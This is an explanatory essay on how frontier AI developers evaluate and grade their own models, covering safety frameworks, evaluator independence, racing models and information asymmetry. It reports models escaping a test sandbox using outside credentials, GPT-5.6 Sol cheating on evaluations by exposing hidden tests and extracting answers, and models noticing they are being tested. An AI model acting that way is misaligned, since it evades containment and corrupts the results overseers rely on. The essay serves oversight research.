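# Frontier AI developers grading their own safety work: incentives, costs and trust

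## How a developer tests and grades its own models

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best-known examples are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Before a developer releases a model, its staff test whether the model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it does things nobody asked it to do. The same company picks most of the tests, runs them, interprets the results, decides whether to release the model and writes the public account. Critics call this self-assessment "grading their own homework", and companies, outside researchers and governments now argue over how much to trust the results.

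Developers assess their models through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or whether a safeguard works. In the usual form, described in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, researchers give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. In a more elaborate evaluation, Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), and a model could solve most of them only by getting out. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Someone at the company still has to decide whether 3.1% is low enough, because no test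 can determine that.

### From the framework to the release

Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, is a convenient example. The process began with Anthropic's safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic published its first in 2023, and such frameworks have since become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The version in force for Opus 5.5, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8 and was the ninth in under three years. The policy is voluntary. The chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to keep the company to its public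 mission.

The framework contains thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which a developer should strengthen its safeguards or halt. Two of Anthropic's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapon, and "CB-2" capabilities if it can replace the few world-class specialists a well-funded team would need to make a novel one. Another threshold covers AI systems with enough access and skill to carry out catastrophic sabotage. The last covers the automation of research, though for now Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research.

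That last threshold has the most exact definition. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The company also counts the threshold as crossed if it sees or expects the rate of AI progress to double and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. In Anthropic's example of doubling, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, so effective scale grows ninefold. At twice that rate, two years of progress happen in one, and effective scale grows 9 × 9, or 81 times. To apply this test, people inside the company have to estimate what progress would have been without AI help, and separate the effect of automation from that of extra staff and computers. Anthropic concedes in the same policy that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations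 it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are the developers, describes a typical order of testing. An internal team first measures the model's capability. If the model crosses a threshold, developers apply safeguards and then assess whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The capability result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model to show its full ability, so weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. In an October 2024 review posted on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked the basic techniques of best-of-N, in which testers sample several answers and keep the best, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which they ask the model to reason step by step. It judged that it was unlikely to have seriously understated its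 models' abilities. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and said the delay had allowed better elicitation. It responded to the missed deadline by lengthening the interval between rounds from three months to six.

After testing a model, the developer has to judge what the results show. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. The main reason is that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and kept several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in that model. The later judgement therefore relies on the earlier one and could repeat any mistake in it.

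For its next release, Mythos 5.2, in November, Anthropic had expert teams work on research tasks with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, though no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic again kept the model below CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed with that decision but complained that readers still do not know what higher number would have changed it. The complaint seems right, because without such a number, a company can see scores rise from model to model without ever getting a result that requires it to act.

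A release decision depends on safeguards as well as capability, because safeguards can make a dangerous ability harder to misuse. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one underlying model in two forms: Fable, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, for everybody, and Mythos, for organisations that apply for access. The developer also tests the safeguards. In early use Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says that its protections are as robust as before. Customers will notice that fewer requests are blocked, but they have to trust Anthropic that the protections are as robust. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic kept the biological safeguards it had used on earlier Fable models, temporarily widened its safety margin against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a safeguard), and reported no evidence of a jailbreak of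 critical severity.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves development and deployment decisions, oversees the resources for carrying out the policy and decides how to interpret it. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models as a group. Internal experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make what the policy calls "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on the resulting deployment plans. The board and the Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. Anthropic needs their approval only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks other companies' models already pose.

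Anthropic has some checks on its self-assessment. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, staff can report breaches anonymously, and about once a year an outside firm reviews whether the company followed its own procedures, though not whether its conclusions were right. The August *Risk Report* (2026) lays out the company's case on misalignment (the danger that a model pursues goals its makers did not intend) in eight claims. It lists among its limitations the possibility that the company's models have stronger covert abilities than the company believes, and it includes Claude's review of the assessment.

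The developer's last step is to publish a system card with the model, reporting its tests and safeguards. In the card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic concludes that the model does not reach CB-2, that there has been no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI, and that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. It adds that outside testing of the model's AI research abilities was consistent with its own conclusion. This is Anthropic's process, and other developers write their own frameworks. Evaluators told NPR that system cards in general can give few details of how a company reached its results.

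### How far one scoring rule can move a result

Scoring can require judgement, as the steps above do, even though it looks mechanical. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, ran into such a case in June 2026 while testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its task horizon. A model's task horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. As eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, this does not measure how long the model can keep running.

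Cheating complicated METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. It then calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

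| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated task horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks measure reliably |

The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, even though the model and the task suite were the same throughout. Each rule is defensible, but each has a drawback. Counting a cheat as a failure may hide the fact that the model could have done the task honestly, counting it as a success rewards cheating, and discarding the attempts left METR without data on several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considered none of the figures robust. It still concluded, from the long-run trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other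 leading models and could not fully automate AI research.

The episode shows how much a tester can decide without doing anything improper. It is not evidence that developers shade their results, because METR is an outsider. METR published all three numbers, but a developer scoring its own model could pick one rule for good reasons, and a reader of the system card might never learn that there were alternatives.

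In November 2026 Anthropic warned that scores can change depending on whether questions are multiple-choice or open, or on how the answer options are arranged. "A safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it," the company wrote in a post covered by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Models also increasingly recognise tests. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated, and Anthropic accepts that this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. Handing the tests to outside testers would not remove this difficulty, because they face it too.

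### Three complaints inside one phrase

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that companies "grading their own homework" has a checkered record in many industries. The phrase conflates three claims, each of which can be true without the others: that developers test too little, that their judgement is biased, and that outsiders could not check even an honest verdict.

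Evidence that developers test too little would be records of the staff, hours and computing power they used, of tests they skipped or cut short, and of elicitation that was weaker than their staff knew how to do. Anthropic's 2024 admission is evidence of this kind, though it comes from the company itself and concerns old models. It isn't evidence of motive, because a team can test too little when it is in a hurry or when nobody yet knows how to build the right test.

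Bias concerns what people conclude from results, so a company could spend heavily on evaluations and still read every ambiguous score in its own favour. Showing such bias requires comparing verdicts on the same evidence from people with and without a stake in the release, or comparing a company's past verdicts with what happened later. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) comes close to the first kind of comparison, because METR saw a private version of the report and extensive other internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

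The threshold is loose enough for honest people to differ over it, so that disagreement isn't proof of bias. thezvi also disputed Anthropic's verdict on AI research for Mythos 5.2, citing a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3. The estimate was for a different internal model, which he considered reasonably close in ability. Since the threshold is 2 and the estimate includes values on both sides of it, his objection is mostly to Anthropic's confidence. He also writes that Anthropic's threshold decisions are good most of the time.

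The remaining claim, that an outsider cannot check the verdict, can be true even if the developer acts in good faith and does enough testing. The relevant evidence is what an outsider can see, reproduce and publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an unusually clear example. METR had broad access to internal data and could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the material was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That may well be a sound reason,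 but it leaves readers relying on METR's word. This is better than relying on Anthropic's, though still some way short of seeing the evidence.

Anthropic's framework also gives insiders a say in when an external review becomes compulsory. The company must obtain a full external review of a Risk Report if it concludes that a model has crossed the AI research threshold and if its officers, board or Trust judge that the redactions prevent readers from assessing the report's conclusions. The Trust can request a review at other times. Without such a request, the requirement applies only if the company has first graded its own model as highly capable.

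### Self-assessment, third-party evaluation and audit

In self-assessment, the developer designs, runs, interprets and reports the tests. In a third-party evaluation, an outside organisation tests the model or a safeguard, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR access to the model and its raw reasoning text, and answered a questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and that it changed no conclusions as a result. But it warned readers not to treat its evaluation as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public material.

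Outside testers do not always check the developer's claims. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes confirming a company's own results, for instance by rerunning its tests, from probing the model with independent methods. It also describes a supplementary role, in which outsiders add expertise or extra staff to the company's own assessment. A system card's statement that an outside body "tested the model" could refer to any of these.

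An audit goes further by checking a developer's claims and practices against a standard, using information that is not public. An evaluator might try to jailbreak Opus 5.5, while an auditor could also ask which unfavourable results reached the chief executive before release and how the company uses its models internally. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for such audits. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an arrangement in which evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, which is an attempt to move up this scale. No law yet requires a developer to use any outside evaluator, according to NPR.

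### Why developers test their own models at all

Internal teams know how they built the model, and they can test unfinished versions that no outsider has seen. They can work quickly too, finding a fault, fixing it and testing again many times before a release. Some of the risk also arises before release, because developers use new models in their own work first. Anthropic's August Risk Report describes a review that takes place before this internal deployment.

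Some test details also need to stay secret, because a full account of how a model helped with a pathogen, or of which prompt defeated a safeguard, would help people who want to cause harm. The Responsible Scaling Policy lists public safety among the reasons for redaction. The tests themselves can also be hazardous. Some run with the standard safeguards switched off, and after incidents in its own evaluations, Anthropic temporarily stopped many of those that give a model internet access.

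The Frontier Model Forum concludes that outside assessments can complement internal ones but cannot replace them. Its members have an interest in that conclusion, but almost no critic disputes it. The audits that Brundage and colleagues want begin with the company's own safety claims, which someone must already have tested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators. He wants laws that require third-party evaluation and set how extensive it should be, but he did not ask for in-house testing to end. Anthropic writes in its policy that the best arrangement is probably for developers to argue that their systems are safe and for third parties to determine whether the arguments are adequate.

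## Why competition and hidden information weaken self-assessment

A developer can care about safety and still test too little, because it pays the full cost of testing while other people bear most of the damage from a fault. Economists call this damage to others an externality. The problem can arise even when nobody lies and the tests are accurate.

### What four more weeks of testing are worth

In an invented example, a model is ready for release but has a 2% chance of containing a serious fault. Four more weeks of testing would catch half of such faults, cutting the chance to 1%. Each week of delay costs the developer $100 million. If the fault reached the public, it would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $50 billion.

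The testing reduces the risk by one percentage point. To the developer, that is worth 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million, while the delay costs $400 million. A developer that looks only at its own accounts will release now, since $20 million would cover only about a day and a half of delay. To everyone combined, including the developer, the testing is worth 1% of $52 billion, or $520 million. That is more than the delay costs, so the testing should go ahead.

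The developer would test if the fault threatened to cost it at least $40 billion, because 1% of $40 billion is $400 million, the cost of the delay. It already stands to lose $2 billion, so it would also have to bear $38 billion, or 76%, of the $50 billion that falls on others.

That figure depends on made-up numbers, including the cost of testing. It also assumes that the developer knows the odds, cares only about expected money and can fix whatever it finds at no cost. Varying the chance of a fault is more informative. If the chance were 1%, testing would be worth only $260 million to everyone, less than it costs, and the developer would be right to release without it. A developer considering only its own interest would not start testing until the chance reached 40%. Between about 1.5% and 40%, testing would be worthwhile for the public but not for the developer.

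The textbook remedy is a tax equal to the expected harm. But the 2% is the developer's private estimate, and another developer might put it at 0.2%. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show that such taxes miss the best outcome because developers disagree about the risks and a regulator cannot observe what they expect. They propose a decision in two stages. An algorithm first goes either straight to release or into a restricted trial, and the trial results then determine whether it is released or withdrawn. An earlier version of the paper with the same title (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) favoured combining mandatory testing with liability for harm. Testing alone was not enough, but the combination came close to the best outcome when testing was cheap. Testing in the example costs $100 million a week, so that result may not apply.

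### Racing against rivals

Much of the $100 million a week is presumably business that goes to competitors. Suppose it is $90 million. If every developer delayed together, each would lose only $10 million a week, so four weeks of testing would cost each one $40 million instead of $400 million. A purely selfish developer would still skip the testing, because it values it at $20 million. Competition and the externality are separate problems. Competition raises the developer's cost of testing, the externality reduces the share of the benefit it receives, and the two effects multiply.

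OpenAI said in its Charter that it was concerned about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already modeled such a race in *Racing to the precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is called "enmity". At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

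If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The team stops cutting when the gain and the loss are equal, at se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en). If that is more than 1, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

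With μ and e both at 1, two teams settle on half of full safety, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance is 80%. Every team would be better off if all of them chose full safety, but any one of them could then gain by cutting its own safety a little. If hostility (e) falls from 1 to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the risk disappears.

More surprisingly, the teams take more risk when they know more about one another. When capabilities are public, the leading team needs only enough recklessness to stay ahead of the runner-up, so its safety depends on the gap between them, and a close race is a dangerous one. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster at e = 1:

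| Teams and weight of capability | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The lower rows are safer because a high μ means that winning the race depends more on capability and less on skimping on safety. Adding teams raises the risk throughout the table, but when each team knows only its own capability, adding teams lowers the risk at higher values of μ.

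The result about information depends heavily on the assumption that the top score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, replaced it with a contest in which a lead only improves the odds of winning. Rivals who learn about each other may then discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut corners. They found that, on balance, public information is less risky than private information, except in races where a small lead nearly decides the winner. Customers can switch to a later AI model, so a small lead probably isn't that decisive in the commercial race.

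In later models, developers have a budget to divide. Firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) split theirs between speed and safety, and as an industry divides into more firms, a fixed pool of resources shifts towards speed. Past a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though the prize has negative expected value. Dziuda explained why in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*: a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. That would explain why executives warn about AI while spending billions on it, without assuming they are hypocrites. Extra resources do not reliably help either. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), the effect of cheaper inputs such as computing power depends on whether safety or performance improves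 faster as computing power grows.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate how much of AI labs' hurry comes from the prize for speed and how much from the externality, which is that each lab counts only its own share of the danger its research adds. In Gan's model, three labs choose how much computing power to put into making their AI more capable, during the stretch from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the labs race, they cover this stretch in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. If the prize no longer depends on speed, the chance of catastrophe from racing drops from 75% to 12%. If each lab instead counts all the danger its own research adds, rather than a one-third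 share, the chance drops to 33%. Either change removes most of the risk, so racing at full speed requires both the prize and the externality.

These results are not forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing labs put half their computing power into research. Even his common rule serves only the labs, since it leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

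In a side calculation, Gan raised the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25%. The chance of catastrophe in the race fell only from 75% to about 54%, partly because the labs responded by moving faster. He concludes that safety audits can lower the risk without slowing the race, since each lab still gains as much from speed. If he is right, better grading deals with only part of the problem.

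People in a laboratory game behaved somewhat as these models suggest. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who competed in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe development, worth one step forward, or Unsafe development, worth a step and a half and a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers expected players to choose more safely at 90% than at 60%, and a player's general attitude to risk to predict unsafe choices, but they found neither effect.

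They then searched the data for other patterns. Players chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so and when they had fallen behind. Because the researchers found these patterns after their main hypotheses failed, the patterns need to be tested in a new experiment before anyone relies on them. Players also bore the risks they took, so the experiment is evidence about racing but not about harm to outsiders. Falling behind doesn't necessarily make a competitor reckless. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled rival states and found that a laggard holds back a risky technology until it catches up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable.

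Hidden information makes racing worse when rivals can respond to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that push a dangerous technology forward until they decide to stop for good. When each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped, they go only so far. When firms find out too slowly, never stopping can become self-enforcing, because a firm that stops cannot count on its rival to notice in time and follow. If each firm is also unsure whether its rival is the type that would ever stop, and trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

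Armstrong and colleagues reached the seemingly opposite conclusion, that more information increases danger, because their teams choose only once. A team that learns its rival is close can only respond by cutting corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other, so one can stop and see whether the other stops too. This is more realistic for frontier developers because they release models repeatedly, though they can rarely observe one another's internal work.

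### How an honest team can miss a danger

Suppose a test detects a dangerous capability 70% of the time when a model has it. A company runs three independent tests of this kind and relies on the most favourable result. It recognises the danger only if all three tests detect it, which happens 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, of the time. It misses the danger the other 66% of the time, whereas a single test chosen in advance would miss it 30% of the time. If the company had treated one detection as enough, the same three tests, at the same cost, would have missed the danger only 2.7% of the time.

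If each test also raises a false alarm on 5% of safe models, a company that follows the cautious rule and heeds every alarm will needlessly delay about 14% of its safe models. This is a good reason to discount some alarms, and a team with a launch date will find it easy to accept.

A company can get to 66% without hiding a bad result. A team might run a test, get an alarm, suspect a mistake in the set-up and try another test, stopping once the model passes. With up to three attempts, this team misses exactly as many dangers as the company that picks the best of three. Each new attempt may be reasonable, because test set-ups do contain mistakes, but the team is double-checking only its alarms and not its passes.

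The arithmetic assumes that the tests fail independently. Tests from one team often share a weakness, such as poor elicitation, and if they always failed together, the company would miss 30% of dangers under any rule. Real cases presumably lie between these two extremes. Shared weaknesses limit the damage from picking favourable results, but they also remove most of the benefit of running three tests.

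People tend to judge evidence more favorably when they like the conclusion it supports. In an experiment in the 1990s, the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues gave people the same file on a lawsuit over a road accident and paid them for accurately guessing what the judge had awarded. People assigned to play the plaintiff guessed higher than people assigned to play the defendant. The gap shrank when participants learned their side only after reading the file, which suggests that their interest had changed how they read the evidence, not merely what they were willing to say about it. Researchers have found similar bias in professional auditors.

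A team that has spent months on a model is in much the same position when a result is ambiguous. It knows which answer lets the launch go ahead, and it can sincerely believe that the result was a false alarm. A company can reduce this risk by setting the tests, the scoring rule and the threshold before it sees any results, though Anthropic, for one, says it cannot yet name all its evaluations in advance. Safety researchers could also be biased towards finding dangers, since that is how they build their reputations. The arithmetic and the lawsuit experiment explain how an honest company could go wrong, but they are not evidence of how often it happens.

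Outsiders then see only part of what had already been selected. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely lets a reader tell whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people could choose what evidence to show others. Choosing which evidence to present often distorted the message more than holding evidence back did. Some recipients also did not fully account for the fact that the evidence had been selected. A system card could therefore mislead readers even if every number in it were true.

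### What a pass is worth to an outsider

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 200 are unsafe. Of the 800 safe models, 95% (760) pass the developer's tests. An honest grader passes 30% of the unsafe models (60), while a lenient grader passes 80% (160).

If an outsider knows that the grader is honest, a pass lowers the risk that a model is unsafe from 20% to 7%, because 60 of the 820 models that pass are unsafe. If the outsider knows that the grader is lenient, the risk falls only to 17%, because 160 of the 920 models that pass are unsafe. An outsider who thinks either kind of grader equally likely should expect an average of 110 unsafe models among 870 passes, a risk of 13%.

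An honest developer in this position knows that it tested properly and can justifiably believe that the risk is 7%. The outsider, also reasoning correctly, believes that it is 13%. This difference is the trust gap. The developer cannot close it by announcing that its tests were honest, because a lenient developer would say the same. If society's limit for release were a 10% risk, the outsider would have to be about 76% sure that the grader was honest before accepting the pass.

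An outside check, unlike the announcement, can reassure outsiders without requiring them to decide whether the developer is honest. Suppose an independent tester, whose mistakes are unrelated to the developer's, passes 95% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones, and the model passes this test too. The outsider's estimate of the chance that the model is unsafe falls from 13% to about 4%, and the honest developer's falls from 7% to about 2%. The gap between them shrinks from five percentage points to two. This result depends on the tester's independence, because a second opinion from someone who makes the same mistakes would add nothing.

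George Akerlof described the commercial side of this problem in his 1970 article *The Market for "Lemons"*. Buyers of used cars cannot tell good ones from bad, so they offer a price that reflects the average quality. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them. The average quality drops, the price falls again, and the market can end up with almost nothing but bad cars, even though many buyers would have paid what a good one was worth. Economists use the term information asymmetry for situations like this, where one side knows something relevant that the other cannot check.

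Careful grading is like a good car in a market where buyers can't tell good cars from lemons. An honest grader rejects 140 of the 200 unsafe models and a lenient one rejects 40, so the honest company faces more delays and repairs. If outsiders treat both companies' passes alike, it gets no extra trust in return, and we would expect companies to grade less carefully over time. The comparison isn't exact, because a driver who buys a lemon suffers for it and will complain, whereas most of the damage from a dangerous model might fall on people who never bought anything. That makes the market less able to correct itself.

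Economists have an optimistic answer to Akerlof called unravelling, which they usually credit to Paul Milgrom. If sellers can prove their quality, the best one will. Buyers then know that the silent sellers are not the best, so the next best has a reason to prove its quality too, and so on until only the worst seller stays silent. If this worked for AI, disclosure laws would be unnecessary, because every developer with decent results would publish the evidence to avoid suspicion.

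Voluntary disclosure works only under certain conditions, some of which Wu (2022) sets out in *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*. The evidence has to be checkable, or a bad developer can make the same claims as a good one. The audience also has to know that the evidence exists. Shishkin (2023), in *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure*, studied a sender who designs its own test and can claim to have obtained no result. When testing is unreliable, this sender prefers a pass/fail test, which shows the audience only which side of a line the quality falls on. Readers learn equally little from a developer's verdict of "below the threshold", though developers may have other reasons to report thresholds.

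Developers that do good safety work also have legitimate safety and commercial reasons to withhold details, so outsiders cannot conclude from silence that a developer's safety work is poor. Developers whose work is poor can therefore stay silent too.

Some private testing is probably still worth keeping. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) compares open tests with tests that only the tester sees, where the tester has a lower safety standard than the person who decides whether to keep a product. In some circumstances, hidden testing leaves both better off. It helps the tester get its way only when the decision maker already leans strongly enough towards keeping the product. Private testing is therefore most likely to help a developer get its way when the public relies on a model and wants to keep using it.

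### What could make a developer test anyway

The argument so far leaves out most of the reasons a company has to be careful. In the invented example, testing cost the developer $400 million and was worth only $20 million to it. Anything that made testing worth $380 million more to the developer would change its decision.

The most likely incentive for safety work is the need to sell a good product. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) observes that spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on quality, so fierce competition should produce a good deal of safety work for many types of accident. A model that ignores instructions or deletes a customer's files is both unsafe and hard to sell. This incentive is enough for faults that customers would notice, but not for rare and extreme dangers, because a customer who wants help with spreadsheets gains nothing from a month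 of tests on whether the model could help design a weapon. The same article argues that AI companies neglect the research needed to investigate such dangers.

Large business customers, such as banks and hospitals, can go further by asking for test results before they sign a contract, running their own trials and buying from another developer. This should protect them from harms they can measure, but it does little for people outside the contract, who can't make such demands.

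Reputation could in principle cover the whole $380 million. The example assumed that a fault would cost the developer $2 billion, but a company worth $1 trillion might lose 4% of its value after a disaster, and that $40 billion loss alone would justify the testing. *To regulate or not* (2019) includes a similar penalty in a model of the race, where a team that develops unsafely is found out with some probability and then earns nothing from its products. Whether cutting corners is profitable in the model therefore depends partly on the probability of discovery.

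Rare faults come to light late. If each release carries a 2% chance of a serious fault at a careless developer and a 1% chance at a careful one, then after ten releases the careless developer has an 82% chance of a clean record and the careful one has a 90% chance. An outsider who initially had no idea which was which, and then saw ten clean releases from one of them, should be only about 53% confident that it is the careful one. Reputation works much better where failures are frequent, or where companies have to report near misses.

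Liability makes the developer pay directly for harm to others. In the example, the developer has to bear only 76% of the outside loss, so a court that always made it pay in full would be more than enough. But victims have to prove what caused their loss, and if damages cannot exceed the harm done, they must succeed in at least 76% of cases. And a firm with $10 billion in assets cannot pay $40 billion in damages. Liability therefore suits harm that people can trace and that the company can afford. Even under a perfect liability rule, a developer that sincerely puts the chance of a fault at 0.2% will test too little, because it expects to pay a tenth as much.

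Insurance can cover losses larger than one company could pay for. Because an insurer has its own money at stake, it has a reason to inspect a developer's tests and charge more if they are sloppy. But an insurer that cannot tell careful developers from careless ones has to charge them the same premium. This is the same problem Akerlof described in the used-car market, where buyers could not tell good cars from bad. The insurer must also be willing to cover extreme losses, which matter most here.

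Employees are better placed than any of these outsiders, because they can see the results. A company would keep four weeks of testing if dropping it meant losing researchers worth more than $380 million to the company. This works only if the staff who care know about the decision, are hard to replace and are free to object or leave. Staff who own shares in the company have a financial reason not to object or leave, and they may also read an ambiguous result more generously, for the reason the lawsuit experiment suggests.

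These forces add up, so none of them has to be enough on its own. If the four weeks of testing also added $200 million to the product's value, the developer would have to bear only 36% of the outside loss instead of 76%. Together, the forces may well be enough for everyday failures.

Self-interest might restrain developers more than the racing models suggest if a catastrophe would ruin them too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two profit-maximising firms that can speed up, slow down or pause while safety research advances at a steady rate. If capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. When the danger is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, they may either race or hold each other to a safe pace. When it is high enough, keeping to the safe pace is an equilibrium and racing by both firms no longer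 is, even without government involvement. However, the firms themselves must believe the danger is high, and the safe pace is harder to sustain if they can hide new capabilities for a time before deploying them.

One company's caution might also lead others to slow down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down when one firm convincingly commits to a slower, safer course. In Gan's less hopeful model, the response depends on how large the prize is compared with what each lab would keep anyway, and with his baseline numbers, a small act of restraint by one lab doesn't change the others' pace. In both models, rivals know how fast the cautious firm is really going, but real competitors would need some way to check.

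## What other industries show about inspectors who work for the inspected

The strongest evidence about inspectors who depend on the companies they inspect comes from a two-year experiment on factory pollution audits in Gujarat, in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They changed who chose and paid the auditors at some plants but not at others, and checked the auditors' readings against independent ones.

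### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, a court order had required the more polluting plants to file an audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, sample the plant's air and water emissions and report the readings to the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. A plant that filed no audit risked being closed and losing its water and electricity.

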